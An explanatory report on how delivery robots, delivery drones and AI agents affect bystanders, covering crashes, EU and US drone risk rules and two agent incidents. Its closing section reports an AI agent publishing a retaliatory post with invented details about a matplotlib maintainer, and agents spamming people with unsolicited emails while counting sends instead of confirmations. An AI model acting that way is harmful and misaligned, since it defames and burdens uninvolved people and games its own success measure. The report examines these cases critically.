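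Shannon appears not to have sued yet, despite the News 12 headline; the report itself says only that he had hired a lawyer to sue. Four days later, on 15 May 2026, the Miami Herald carried a Newsweek article saying that the lawyer, Adam Lederman, had not filed the suit but intended to very soon. The latest report, on 17 July, says Shannon still "plans to sue" Uber and an autonomous vehicle company (Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

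Two earlier cases also involve claims of serious injury by a delivery robot, although Lederman said this might be the first reported case. Perez's injury came two years before this one. In the other case, a man on an electric bicycle in Austin, Texas, says an Avride robot failed to yield at an intersection on 10 September 2024 and seriously injured him. He is seeking up to $250,000, according to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025). Avride denies the allegations and says the cyclist's negligence contributed to the crash.

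A less serious collision in Philadelphia resembles both the Arizona and Jersey City cases. In spring 2026, an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind at a street corner. She kicked it, and it came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). Avride said the robot had been completing a turn.

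In all three places, people described a robot that kept moving or came back after a collision. The simplest remedy would be for any robot that touches a person to stop until a remote worker has looked at what happened. This would sometimes leave a robot blocking the pavement because a passer-by had kicked it for fun, but usually for only a minute or two.

### Blocked ramps and broken glass

A stationary robot can also endanger people. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to use on the far side. The traffic lights were about to change, and she had to force her wheelchair up over the kerb. The university suspended the robot trial after she described the incident publicly.

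Most pedestrians can step around a delivery robot. A wheelchair user often has only one kerb ramp onto the pavement, so a robot blocking it can leave them in front of traffic. On a narrow pavement, a robot can force them to turn back and look for another ramp. Blind pedestrians may not notice a low, quiet robot or see any lights that signal its next move. Software can reduce these dangers by never letting the robot stop on a kerb ramp, and by making it wait well back from the ramp when someone is crossing towards it.

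This kind of harm rarely appears in accident statistics. Ackerman was not hit, and a person who gives up on a route because robots keep blocking it leaves no record. Such harm may still be the most common kind that delivery robots do to disabled people, but nobody has good enough data to say.

Delivery robots have caused both obstruction and damage in Chicago. On 22 March 2026 a Serve Robotics robot smashed through the glass of a bus shelter. Two days later one from Coco Robotics collided with a different shelter. Nobody was hurt. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three of the robot's sensors had failed simultaneously. He described the company's approach as "Swiss cheese", meaning that several imperfect layers of protection are meant to cover one another's gaps.

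Layered safeguards work well only if the layers fail for different reasons. Clear glass can be hard for both cameras and laser sensors to detect, so adding more of either does not help much. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that dirt and snow make the glass easier to see in winter, while rain can wash it clean. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing a sensor that uses ultrasound, which does not pass through glass. Ultrasound would be a much better additional layer because it relies on a different physical effect.

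In Coco's crash, poor light had made the glass hard to detect, but a remote worker also chose to steer the robot around a post and through the shelter. Coco has since told its staff never to drive through bus shelters, and Serve has programmed its robots to slow down near them. These changes are sensible, but both companies made them only after a robot had broken a shelter, where people sit and wait.

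On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement as they left their station for the day. The company blamed a deployment error that made the robots reroute simultaneously, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A runner could joke about the blockage, but a wheelchair user might have been unable to get past. As with Waymo's school-bus fault, one error affected several machines at once.

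### The work of making way

Two people walking towards each other watch each other and adjust a little. *Walking with Robots*, a 2026 study of cleaning robots at a European airport, examined what happens when one of the two is a machine. The researchers recorded six hours of video of two cleaning systems during normal working hours. An airport suits such a study because most passengers meet a particular robot only once, so they must rely on general expectations rather than experience with it.

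The robots were technically proficient but disrupted the people around them in three ways. They adjusted poorly to people's paths. They did not detect which people were together, whereas human pedestrians generally avoid walking through a group. They also did not account for how people were using a place, such as for waiting or queuing. A robot can therefore avoid every collision and still be a nuisance, because the people around it have to do most of the adjusting.

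A recurring difficulty, which researchers call the "halting problem", begins when a robot stops suddenly and the person in front of it cannot tell whether it is giving way, has detected something or has broken down. The person stops as well, and both may then start moving at the same moment and stop again. Earlier research found the same pattern with self-driving cars, which sometimes appeared to be waiting for another car but set off just as the other car did.

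The study is better evidence of how these difficulties arise than of how common they are. The researchers deliberately looked for difficulties, and a robot that mops an airport floor differs from one that delivers food on a street. But they also review field studies of delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea, which repeatedly found the same accommodation work on pavements.

Bystanders sometimes help the robots as well as stepping aside for them. During the early months of robot deliveries in Tallinn, passers-by freed robots that were stuck in snow, and researchers thought the machines' cute appearance encouraged people to help. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that one robot used a synthesised voice to ask an Estonian diplomat for help. On a Los Angeles campus, bystanders moved discarded electric scooters out of the way of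 several stranded robots and became irritated when the robots did not respond, according to The Star's *Kicks, pranks, dog pee* (2022).

Many people are happy to help delivery robots, and a few seconds of help is not much of a burden. But the delivery company benefits from this work without paying for it and cannot count on getting it. Some people cannot help at all. A person with a walking frame can't easily step off the kerb to let a robot through, and a robot that requires this is badly designed for the street.

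Bystanders also have to work out what the robot will do next, and a wrong guess can be dangerous. Perez assumed that a robot driving away from her would keep going. Robots could make this easier by signalling turns and reversals, following smooth and predictable paths, and slowing gradually instead of freezing. The signals have to be obvious to someone who has never seen the robot before.

### A robot with a pedestrian's rights

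Virginia passed the first American state law for pavement robots in 2017, allowing robots weighing up to 50 pounds (23 kg) to travel at up to 10 mph. Other states followed. Most of these state laws call the machines "personal delivery devices" and give them many of the rights and duties of pedestrians. Pennsylvania went further and classified them as pedestrians (Kingson, 2021, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*).

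Pennsylvania's 2020 law is also one of the most permissive on size, and it allows robots much more dangerous than those people now meet. They can weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo and travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 25 mph on roads. A robot at Pennsylvania's pavement limits would have about 16 times the kinetic energy of one at Virginia's original limits, and about 21 times that of an empty Avride robot at full speed.

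Texas's 2019 law allows robots to travel at up to 10 mph in pedestrian areas and 20 mph at the side of a road. They must follow the rules for pedestrians, yield to all other traffic, including people on foot, and avoid unreasonably obstructing anybody. The company must carry at least $100,000 of general liability insurance, while the Austin cyclist is claiming up to $250,000. The insurance minimum does not limit what a company owes, but if a small company had only the minimum cover and few assets, an injured person might never collect the rest. Carey gives Arizona's minimum as $10,000, which would barely cover a short hospital stay, but this may be a mistake because such laws usually require $100,000.

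There is a practical case for treating delivery robots as pedestrians. It establishes where they may go and which signals they must obey, and it requires drivers to stop for them at crossings. Drivers often can't tell quickly what is in front of them, so a rule that let them ignore robots might endanger small children, whom they could mistake for robots.

But pedestrian law relies on people's fear of being killed, which keeps most of them from crossing against a red light even when no police officer is watching. A robot has no such fear, and its owner risks only a damaged machine. Pedestrians also rarely hurt anyone else, so the law does not require them to carry insurance, report collisions or pass a test. A company that sends hundreds of machines onto the pavement should at least have to carry insurance, report collisions and show that the machines can recognise a traffic signal.

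The duty to yield is the most useful protection in these laws for pedestrians, but it is vague. A robot that stops in front of a wheelchair has arguably yielded, even though it is blocking the way. A clearer rule would require the robot to leave enough room for a wheelchair to pass and forbid it to wait on kerb ramps or on the raised paving that guides blind people.

### Pilots, caps and bans

Chicago's City Council approved a pilot programme in 2022. Coco's robots began to appear in two wards in late 2024, and Serve launched 50 more across much of the North and West Sides in September 2025. By spring 2026 about 100 robots were operating in the city. The programme ends in May 2027 unless the council renews it.

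The expiry date is a strength because it requires the companies to persuade the council that the robots should stay. Under a permanent permit, the burden of proof would fall on residents who wanted them removed. The city was slower to set up a way of gathering evidence, adding a category for robot complaints to its 311 service line only in December 2025, about a year after the first robots arrived. By then Josh Robertson, a resident, had started a petition to pause the programme until the city held a public hearing. The petition has collected more than 4,300 signatures, and its incident form has received more than 1,000 reports. These reports are useful as leads, but people who sign such a petition are not a representative sample, and nobody has checked every report.

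In December 2017, after considering a complete ban, San Francisco's supervisors allowed companies to test up to three robots each, with a limit of nine in the whole city. The robots could go no faster than 3 mph, had to stay in certain mainly industrial districts, and needed a human attendant within 30 feet (9 metres). A trained attendant at that distance can move a robot off a kerb ramp or help someone it has knocked down. But paying someone to walk beside every robot removes most of the commercial reason for using them.

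A small cap also means that evidence accumulates very slowly. Nine robots each driving 20 miles a day would need about 15 years to cover a million miles. They could reveal obvious design faults in that time, such as stopping on ramps, but not how often robots cause serious injuries.

In December 2021, Toronto's council barred delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes, at least until Ontario had a pilot scheme in place. The city's accessibility committee had warned about the hazards for disabled people. A ban protects those residents completely from the robots, but the city gives up any benefit from fewer delivery vehicles and leaves other cities to discover the technology's faults.

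Of these approaches, a pilot with an expiry date seems best for robots as light and slow as those now in use, provided the city sets conditions before the first delivery. The city could start with a few dozen robots on wide pavements, require companies to report every contact with a person and every blocked ramp, and allow more robots only if the results are good. Chicago's pilot had an expiry date but gathered too little evidence early on. A ban is easier to justify where pavements are too narrow for a robot and a wheelchair to pass each other, because better software cannot fix that.

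### Deliveries completed and injuries uncounted

The companies base their case mainly on their experience and on the traffic they say their robots replace. Starship has made nine million deliveries and has said that its robots make more than 100,000 road crossings a day. Coco says its robots have travelled more than a million miles making deliveries. Serve says it has completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. Kashani argues that every robot trip is "one less trip a car has to make", and that this would make the city safer overall.

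The argument has force where a robot replaces a car or van. A two-tonne van can kill a pedestrian in a way that an Avride robot almost certainly cannot, and the van may also block a bike lane or a kerb ramp while the driver drops off a meal. Someone who objects to a robot on the pavement should consider what would otherwise have brought the food.

But one robot trip does not always replace one car trip. Starship's service with Uber Eats delivers up to two miles away, and many couriers cover that distance by bicycle or scooter. Some customers would have walked to the restaurant or cooked at home. No one can estimate how many van or car trips the robots avoid unless the companies publish what each delivery replaced. Even when a robot replaces a car, some of the remaining risk moves from the road to the pavement, onto people who were previously fairly safe from vehicles. Koopman and Widen warn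 about this kind of risk transfer.

A large number of crossings is also weak evidence of safety unless someone counts the injuries. A robot fleet that made 100,000 crossings a day and crossed wrongly once in a million attempts would still make an error about every ten days. Most of those errors would harm nobody, but a few might happen in front of a bus.

Mileage can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a company's robots had driven a million miles without injuring anyone. By a standard statistical rule, their true rate could still be as high as three injuries per million miles, not far below the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Robots also travel more slowly than cars, so they spend much more time among pedestrians per mile. Injuries per delivery or per hour on the pavement would be fairer measures.

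No federal agency in the United States appears to collect such figures. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested that the Philadelphia Inquirer try NHTSA. NHTSA replied that a slow robot travelling mostly on pavements is not a motor vehicle under its governing statute, and referred complaints to state and local authorities. Delivery robots therefore have no equivalent of the crash reports that let researchers study Waymo.

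Pennsylvania is an exception. Companies there must report incidents to the state's transport department within 24 hours, and the department can suspend or revoke their permission to operate. Avride reported the collision with Gordon-Washington, which the department says was the first such collision officially reported in the state, although the law dates from 2020. This could mean that collisions are rare or that people don't know where to report them. Gordon-Washington made about ten calls over half a day, to Uber, Avride, the city and several agencies, trying to report hers. Avride's robots carry a telephone number and a QR code, but the company publishes no count of complaints or incidents.

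A useful national record would include injuries with no direct contact, like those in Tallinn, as well as falls, blocked ramps and crossings against a signal. It would also need each fleet's operating hours and mileage so that researchers could calculate rates. The companies already log most of this information because they need it to run their robots.

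## Delivery drones and uninvolved people

Delivery drones carry small parcels from a depot to a customer's garden or drive, usually out of sight of the people responsible for the flight. Amazon's current model, the MK30, weighs more than 80 pounds (36 kg), according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, and has a top speed of 67 mph (108 km/h) (DroneDJ, 2025). Most people under its route did not order anything and may not know it is there. An MK30 that lost all power at 66 metres, as one did in a test, would reach the ground in about four seconds.

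Under European Union law, where a drone may fly depends partly on whether the people below have agreed to take part. American law limits the injury a small drone may cause, and regulators approve heavier delivery drones case by case.

### Who counts as involved

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines uninvolved persons as people who are not participating in a drone operation or "who are not aware of the instructions and safety precautions" from its operator. Either condition is enough, so an actor on a film set who has agreed to the flight but missed the briefing is still uninvolved.

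In *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets three conditions for counting as involved in a drone flight. The person must explicitly consent, for example to the drone flying overhead, and must receive instructions for an emergency. They must also be free to watch the drone and move out of its way, so anyone busy with something else does not count as involved.

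According to EASA, attending an event does not make someone an involved person in a drone operation, even if the ticket carries a notice. The operator needs each person's explicit consent and must make sure they understand the risk. Most concertgoers would also fail the requirement that they be able to keep track of the drone, because they are watching the stage. This test is much stricter than the one a robotaxi passenger meets by accepting terms of service.

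EASA also treats the driver of a car under a drone as uninvolved, since the drone could distract the driver and cause a crash without touching the car. The definition can therefore cover indirect harm such as the bus passengers in Tallinn suffered. Britain has kept the category, and the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions*, likewise treats people as uninvolved unless they have received clear instructions for the whole flight.

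A delivery company has to plan as if everybody below were uninvolved, because it cannot brief a whole suburb and ask everyone in it to watch for drones. That often includes the customer, who may be indoors when the parcel arrives.

### How the permitted flights change

The European Commission divides drone operations into three categories by risk. Operations in the "open" category need no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within the pilot's sight and, in most cases, fly no higher than 120 metres. It may not fly over assemblies of people, meaning crowds too dense for people to move away. The table gives the main limits for drones that meet the current manufacturing standards.

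| Drone in the open category | Limit around uninvolved people |
|---|---|
| Under 250 g | May fly over individuals |
| Under 900 g | The pilot must not expect to fly over anyone, and must minimise the time overhead if it happens |
| Under 4 kg | No flight over them, and a horizontal distance of 30 m, or 5 m in a low-speed mode |
| Under 25 kg | Nobody at risk in the flying area, and 150 m from residential, commercial, industrial or recreational areas |

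A film crew can fly a 3 kg drone directly over actors who have agreed and been briefed, but must keep it at least 30 metres from somebody watching over the fence.

Delivery drones that fly out of sight or drop parcels do not fit the "open" category and usually need an authorisation in the "specific" category, for which the operator must assess the risk. The most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, fall into the "certified" category, whose rules are closer to those for conventional aircraft.

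### How SORA sets the safety demanded

The usual risk assessment method in the specific category is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA adopted version 2.5 in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. This target is meant to keep drones from posing more risk to them than conventional aviation does, a level of risk EASA treats as socially acceptable.

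The operator first maps the planned flight, a margin for deviations from which the drone can recover, and a buffer on the ground where it should come down if the operator loses control. By default, the buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground. The operator then finds the highest population density in the mapped area and combines it with the drone's size and maximum speed to get a starting risk class. The table gives the classes for the three smallest sizes.

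| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved people only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

At 30 metres per second, the MK30 is too fast for the smallest size category. If it is no more than 3 metres across, it would start in class 6 over a typical suburb and in class 1 over a site open only to involved people.

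Using the highest density along a route instead of the average can put a flight in a higher class. If nine-tenths of a route crosses farmland with 10 people per square kilometre and the rest crosses a town with 1,000, the average is 109, which would put the whole flight one class lower than the town's density does. The consultancy Egis reports that drone operators used to average in this way. Averaging suits airliners better, because passengers are exposed throughout the flight, whereas a person in the town is exposed only while the drone is near.

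Next, the operator can subtract points for measures that protect people on the ground. Each point generally represents about a tenfold reduction in risk. Sheltering, meaning that most people are under roofs the drone cannot penetrate, is worth one or two points. Restrictions on when and where the drone flies are also worth one or two points, as are devices such as parachutes that soften the impact. Observers who watch the ground during the flight are worth one point. If the final class is above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

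The operator separately assesses the risk of hitting other aircraft. The two results determine an assurance level from I to VI. This level sets how strong the evidence must be for 17 safety objectives in areas such as design, maintenance, training and human error. The operator must also show that a drone out of control is unlikely to reach a more crowded area nearby, and then submit the evidence to the national authority.

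### A worked example

The following assumptions give a rough estimate of the ground risk:

- The drone flies over 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. They are spread evenly and are all outdoors.
- It loses control once in 10,000 flight hours, and each loss of control ends in a crash at a random point on the route.
- Each crash affects 10 square metres and kills anyone there.

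The expected number of deaths per flight hour is the rate of losing control, multiplied by the population density and the impact area:

0.0001 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.000001

This is one death per million flight hours, so the operation just misses a target of *fewer* than one. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|
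| None | 1 |
| Nine people in ten are under roofs that stop the drone | 0.1 |
| A parachute always opens and cuts the chance of death to 10% | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.01 |
| Both, but the parachute fails one time in five | 0.028 |
| No protection, over a street market with 20,000 people per km² | 20 |

The risk reductions from sheltering and a parachute multiply, but much of the parachute's benefit is quickly lost as it becomes less reliable. People lose the protection of shelter when they come outside, and a heavy drone may go through a roof. Even a perfect parachute would leave the risk at the market at twice the target.

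The risk is also proportional to the impact area. EASA calls this the "critical area" and has published separate *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024). A large drone that comes down at a shallow angle sweeps a longer strip of ground than one that drops vertically. A crash affecting 50 square metres instead of 10 would carry five times the risk.

The rate at which drones lose control is the least certain number. To show with reasonable statistical confidence that a drone loses control no more than once in 10,000 hours, an operator would need to fly it for about 30,000 hours without losing control. Few new designs have that record, so SORA relies heavily on engineering evidence.

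The credits can also change who checks that evidence. A small, slow drone in this example starts in class 5. If the risk from other aircraft is low, class 5 leads to level IV, where EASA must verify the design. A one-point credit for sheltering lowers the flight to level III, where the national authority may accept the designer's own statement. People indoors face less danger, but anyone in the garden then depends on a design that may have received less independent checking.

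### American rules on flight over people

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). The pilot may fly over people who directly participate in the operation, or who are under a roof or in a stationary vehicle that gives reasonable protection. Flight over anyone else is normally allowed only in one of four categories:

- **Category 1:** the drone weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 g) and has no exposed rotors that could cut skin.
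- **Category 2:** an impact must injure a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, and the rotors must not be able to cut skin.
- **Category 3:** the energy threshold is 25 foot-pounds, with the same rule on rotors. The drone may not fly over open-air assemblies. It may fly over other people only on a closed site where everyone has notice of the flight, or if it does not stay over anyone who is neither participating nor sheltered.
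- **Category 4:** the drone has an airworthiness certificate that permits flight over people.

Eleven foot-pounds is about 15 joules, the energy of a 1 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Twenty-five foot-pounds is about 34 joules, the energy of the same weight dropped from 3.5 metres. An 80-pound drone at 67 mph has about 16,000 joules, nearly 500 times the higher figure. Even if a parachute slowed it to 5 metres per second, it would still have about 450 joules. The drone would not transfer all its energy to the person it hit, but the gap is too large for that to make much difference.

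Part 107 limits how badly one impact may injure somebody, while SORA limits how often crashes may kill people. The injury limit is easier to verify because a laboratory can test an impact without waiting for 30,000 flight hours. But it does not account for reliability, and it would exclude almost any drone that can carry a useful parcel several miles. Under Category 3, notifying people is enough on a closed American site, whereas EASA requires each person's agreement.

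Amazon's drone deliveries come under Part 135, the rules for air carriers, with exemptions granted by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA proposed a general framework, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that it would let companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without case-specific waivers. The FAA would have to approve the area of operation, and drones would normally stay below 400 feet (122 metres). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, companies with an operating certificate would have more freedom to fly over people but would need further safety procedures and a training programme.

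The proposal would also place a new duty on some people outside the operation. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a delivery drone. Exceptions would apply near airports and over the most densely populated areas. As in Andrew Ng's proposal for pedestrians, others would be expected to adapt to the new machine, although pilots, unlike pedestrians, are trained and licensed. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.

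Part 108 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July, and Ryan reported on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, that it was still there. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the rule's contents were not public, so the final provisions on flight over people may differ from the proposal.

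### Two drones and one crane

On the morning of 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart, according to the NTSB's factual report, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Amazon's ground staff scanned the surrounding rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning they scanned at about 6:58 and found no obstructions. A construction crew raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, to an estimated 197 feet (60 metres). Amazon's planned route crossed the site at about 200 feet.

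The first drone hit the crane at 9:49. Flight data in NTSB Reports show that the second drone left the depot at 9:56, seven minutes later. It struck the crane at 9:58, while the crane operator was still assessing the first impact. Both drones fell to the ground, and a battery fire broke out.

The crane was hard to detect with a twice-daily scan, but the second collision should have been much easier to prevent. Amazon could have held every flight on that route as soon as it unexpectedly lost contact with the first drone. The NTSB has given no probable cause, and it is unclear how quickly Amazon's staff knew what had happened.

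Amazon stopped deliveries in Arizona the next day and resumed them a day later (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The company said its own review had found no fault in the system, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions (Particle.news, *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*). More inspections would shorten the time between scans, but a crane can go up in half an hour. A drone that could reliably detect a crane on its own would protect bystanders better.

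The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about a larger cargo drone, the Pelican Cargo, which crashed in March 2026. NTSB Reports (2026) gives the probable cause as an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission plan, which led the wing to hit a tree. The operator had also missed a taller tree during planning. The aircraft had no laser sensor or similar equipment that could have detected the tree and aborted the landing.

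Sensors can fail too. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones shut off their propellers in mid-air, four minutes apart, at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that a software update had made their laser sensors more likely to give false readings in rain. Because of these readings, the software treated the drones as if they had landed, when one was still 66 metres up. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the NTSB's probable cause for one crash as an improper altitude indication after the update. Amazon had also left out a backup sensor that its previous model carried.

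Amazon then changed the software to use several sensor inputs, and the FAA approved the update in March 2025 (DroneXL, 2025). The company would not explain the correction in detail. The worked example treats the parachute as independent of whatever brings the drone down, and this failure suggests that assumption may not hold. If the same software had controlled a parachute, the parachute might have stayed shut because the software had registered the drone as landed.

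Both pairs of crashes had a shared cause. A fleet that averages one loss of control per 10,000 hours could have isolated failures, or it could fly safely for months until rain brings down several drones in an afternoon. In the second case, operators can prevent some of the later crashes by grounding the fleet after the first.

### Cables beside the customer's house

The danger extends to the delivery site. On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an overhead internet cable just after making a delivery. Amazon said this triggered a "safe contingent landing", which brings the drone down immediately, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. Amazon itself reported the incident to the FAA. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported that the NTSB chose not to investigate.

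A year later, on 20 November 2026, another Amazon drone hit a cable after a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, the drone lost a propeller as it climbed away, came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed, and became entangled in power lines. The electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove the drone. Carmody (2026) reports in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information* that nobody on the ground was hurt.

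The FAA is still investigating the Michigan crash, so its cause may differ from that of the Texas crash. But thin cables are common around American homes, and a drone must pass close to them whenever it descends to a garden. Two similar collisions suggest that Amazon had not solved this problem by late 2026. In Michigan, the drone ended up on the roof of a bystander whose next-door neighbour had ordered shampoo.

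### What the calculation leaves out

SORA counts deaths from sudden events such as crashes. EASA explains that deaths are well defined and almost never go unreported. This makes the statistics reliable, but a falling drone that blinded somebody would not count towards the target, and neither would smoke from a battery fire that put someone in hospital for a night.

Damage to critical infrastructure also needs a separate assessment. This matters after the Michigan crash because even a short power cut can endanger a neighbour who depends on medical equipment at home.

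SORA also does not cover privacy or environmental protection. The MK30 navigates with cameras, which pass over gardens and bedroom windows whether or not anyone keeps the images. National authorities may consider privacy and disruption to a community when they authorise flights, but SORA includes no measure of either. Operators get credit under SORA for fitting a parachute, but not for using a quieter rotor or a camera that deletes its images.

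DroneDJ reports that people complained about the noise of Amazon's earlier drones, and that the company said in 2025 it had received no complaints about the quieter MK30. That is mildly encouraging, but the service was still small. If a depot sent 500 flights over the same street in a 14-hour day, one would pass about every 100 seconds. Residents who could tolerate a single flight might find that many unbearable.

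Repeated flights also concentrate the danger. Suppose each of those 500 flights spends one minute over a neighbourhood of one square kilometre, for a total of about 3,000 flight hours a year. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a person who is always outdoors has an annual risk of death of about 3 in a million if the flights are spread evenly. If the flights all follow a corridor 100 metres wide, the risk to a person beneath it is about 30 in a million.

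The risk per flight hour is the same in both cases because the drones pass over the same density of people. Yet the corridor exposes some residents to three times the level of risk at which Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises against new housing near chemical plants. Spending nine-tenths of the time under a solid roof would reduce the risk to about 3 in a million. A target per flight hour cannot reveal this concentration of risk, whether or not it is fair. An authority could detect it by also limiting the annual risk to the most exposed household, which would require operators to disclose how often they fly over each street.

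## Software agents that act on strangers

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or an email account. It can write to strangers or publish things about them, which makes them bystanders in the same sense as a pedestrian beside a robotaxi, even though the agent cannot physically hit them.

Two cases from the winter of 2025–26 are unusually well documented, one because the person affected investigated what had happened and the other because the organisers published their agents' logs.

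### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

On 10 February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the request. The project requires that a human understand any new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

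The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account, in which the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. The operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file's one firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private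 information, and everything else was "fair game".

None of these instructions was an order to attack anybody, and the operator denies having read the post before it went online. But telling a program to stand its ground, publish often and not ask first removes most of the chances to stop such a post.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. A human is therefore unlikely to have typed everything, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any point. The operator also had an interest in playing down their part, and nobody can verify their story.

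The operator could have stopped the agent at any time. After the post drew complaints, they told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. The companies that supplied its models were less able to stop it, because the operator switched between several of them and none could see everything the agent did. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, could have suspended it, but probably only after the post was public. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

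Shambaugh could only answer in public, and he spent hours that day writing his own account. He was better prepared than most people would be, because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his personal details from data brokers. Even so, he reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The comments show that the post persuaded some readers, though they are not a representative sample.

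The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Ars withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. They corrected the error quickly because they had names and reputations to protect, whereas Rathbun's operator was anonymous.

### The AI Village's acts of kindness

Sage, an American non-profit, runs the AI Village, a public experiment that gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts and sets them open-ended goals. On 22 December 2025 an organiser told ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. According to the instructions in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

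The requirement for confirmation did little for the recipients, since an agent could meet it only after contacting them. In practice, the agents counted emails sent rather than confirmations. One agent thanked an educational charity in a message marked "no reply needed", which made confirmation unlikely.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, on Christmas Day. The agent found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which works even when a programmer's profile hides their email. It sent Pike six paragraphs of thanks, checked that its count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59, and recorded the act as complete.

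Pike wrote on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, had received a similar email and replied "Stop". Another programmer, Dan Abramov, asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed that spamming people is not kind. AI Digest's AI-written summary, which may contain errors, reports hundreds of emails in total and one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

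The organisers of the AI Village had good reason to act before 26 December. In November they had reported that some of their agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses, so many probably reached nobody. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator, later conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions then. On 26 December the team told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and later that day barred them from posting code or comments on GitHub.

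Binksmith's defence was that researchers can't learn how agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, without letting them deal with the real world. That is a fair reason to give an agent an email account, but a weaker one for letting it write to anyone, because the organisers could have recruited volunteers to receive the messages. The agents later built a web form where people could ask for help, but the organisers had not approved it by the end of the week.

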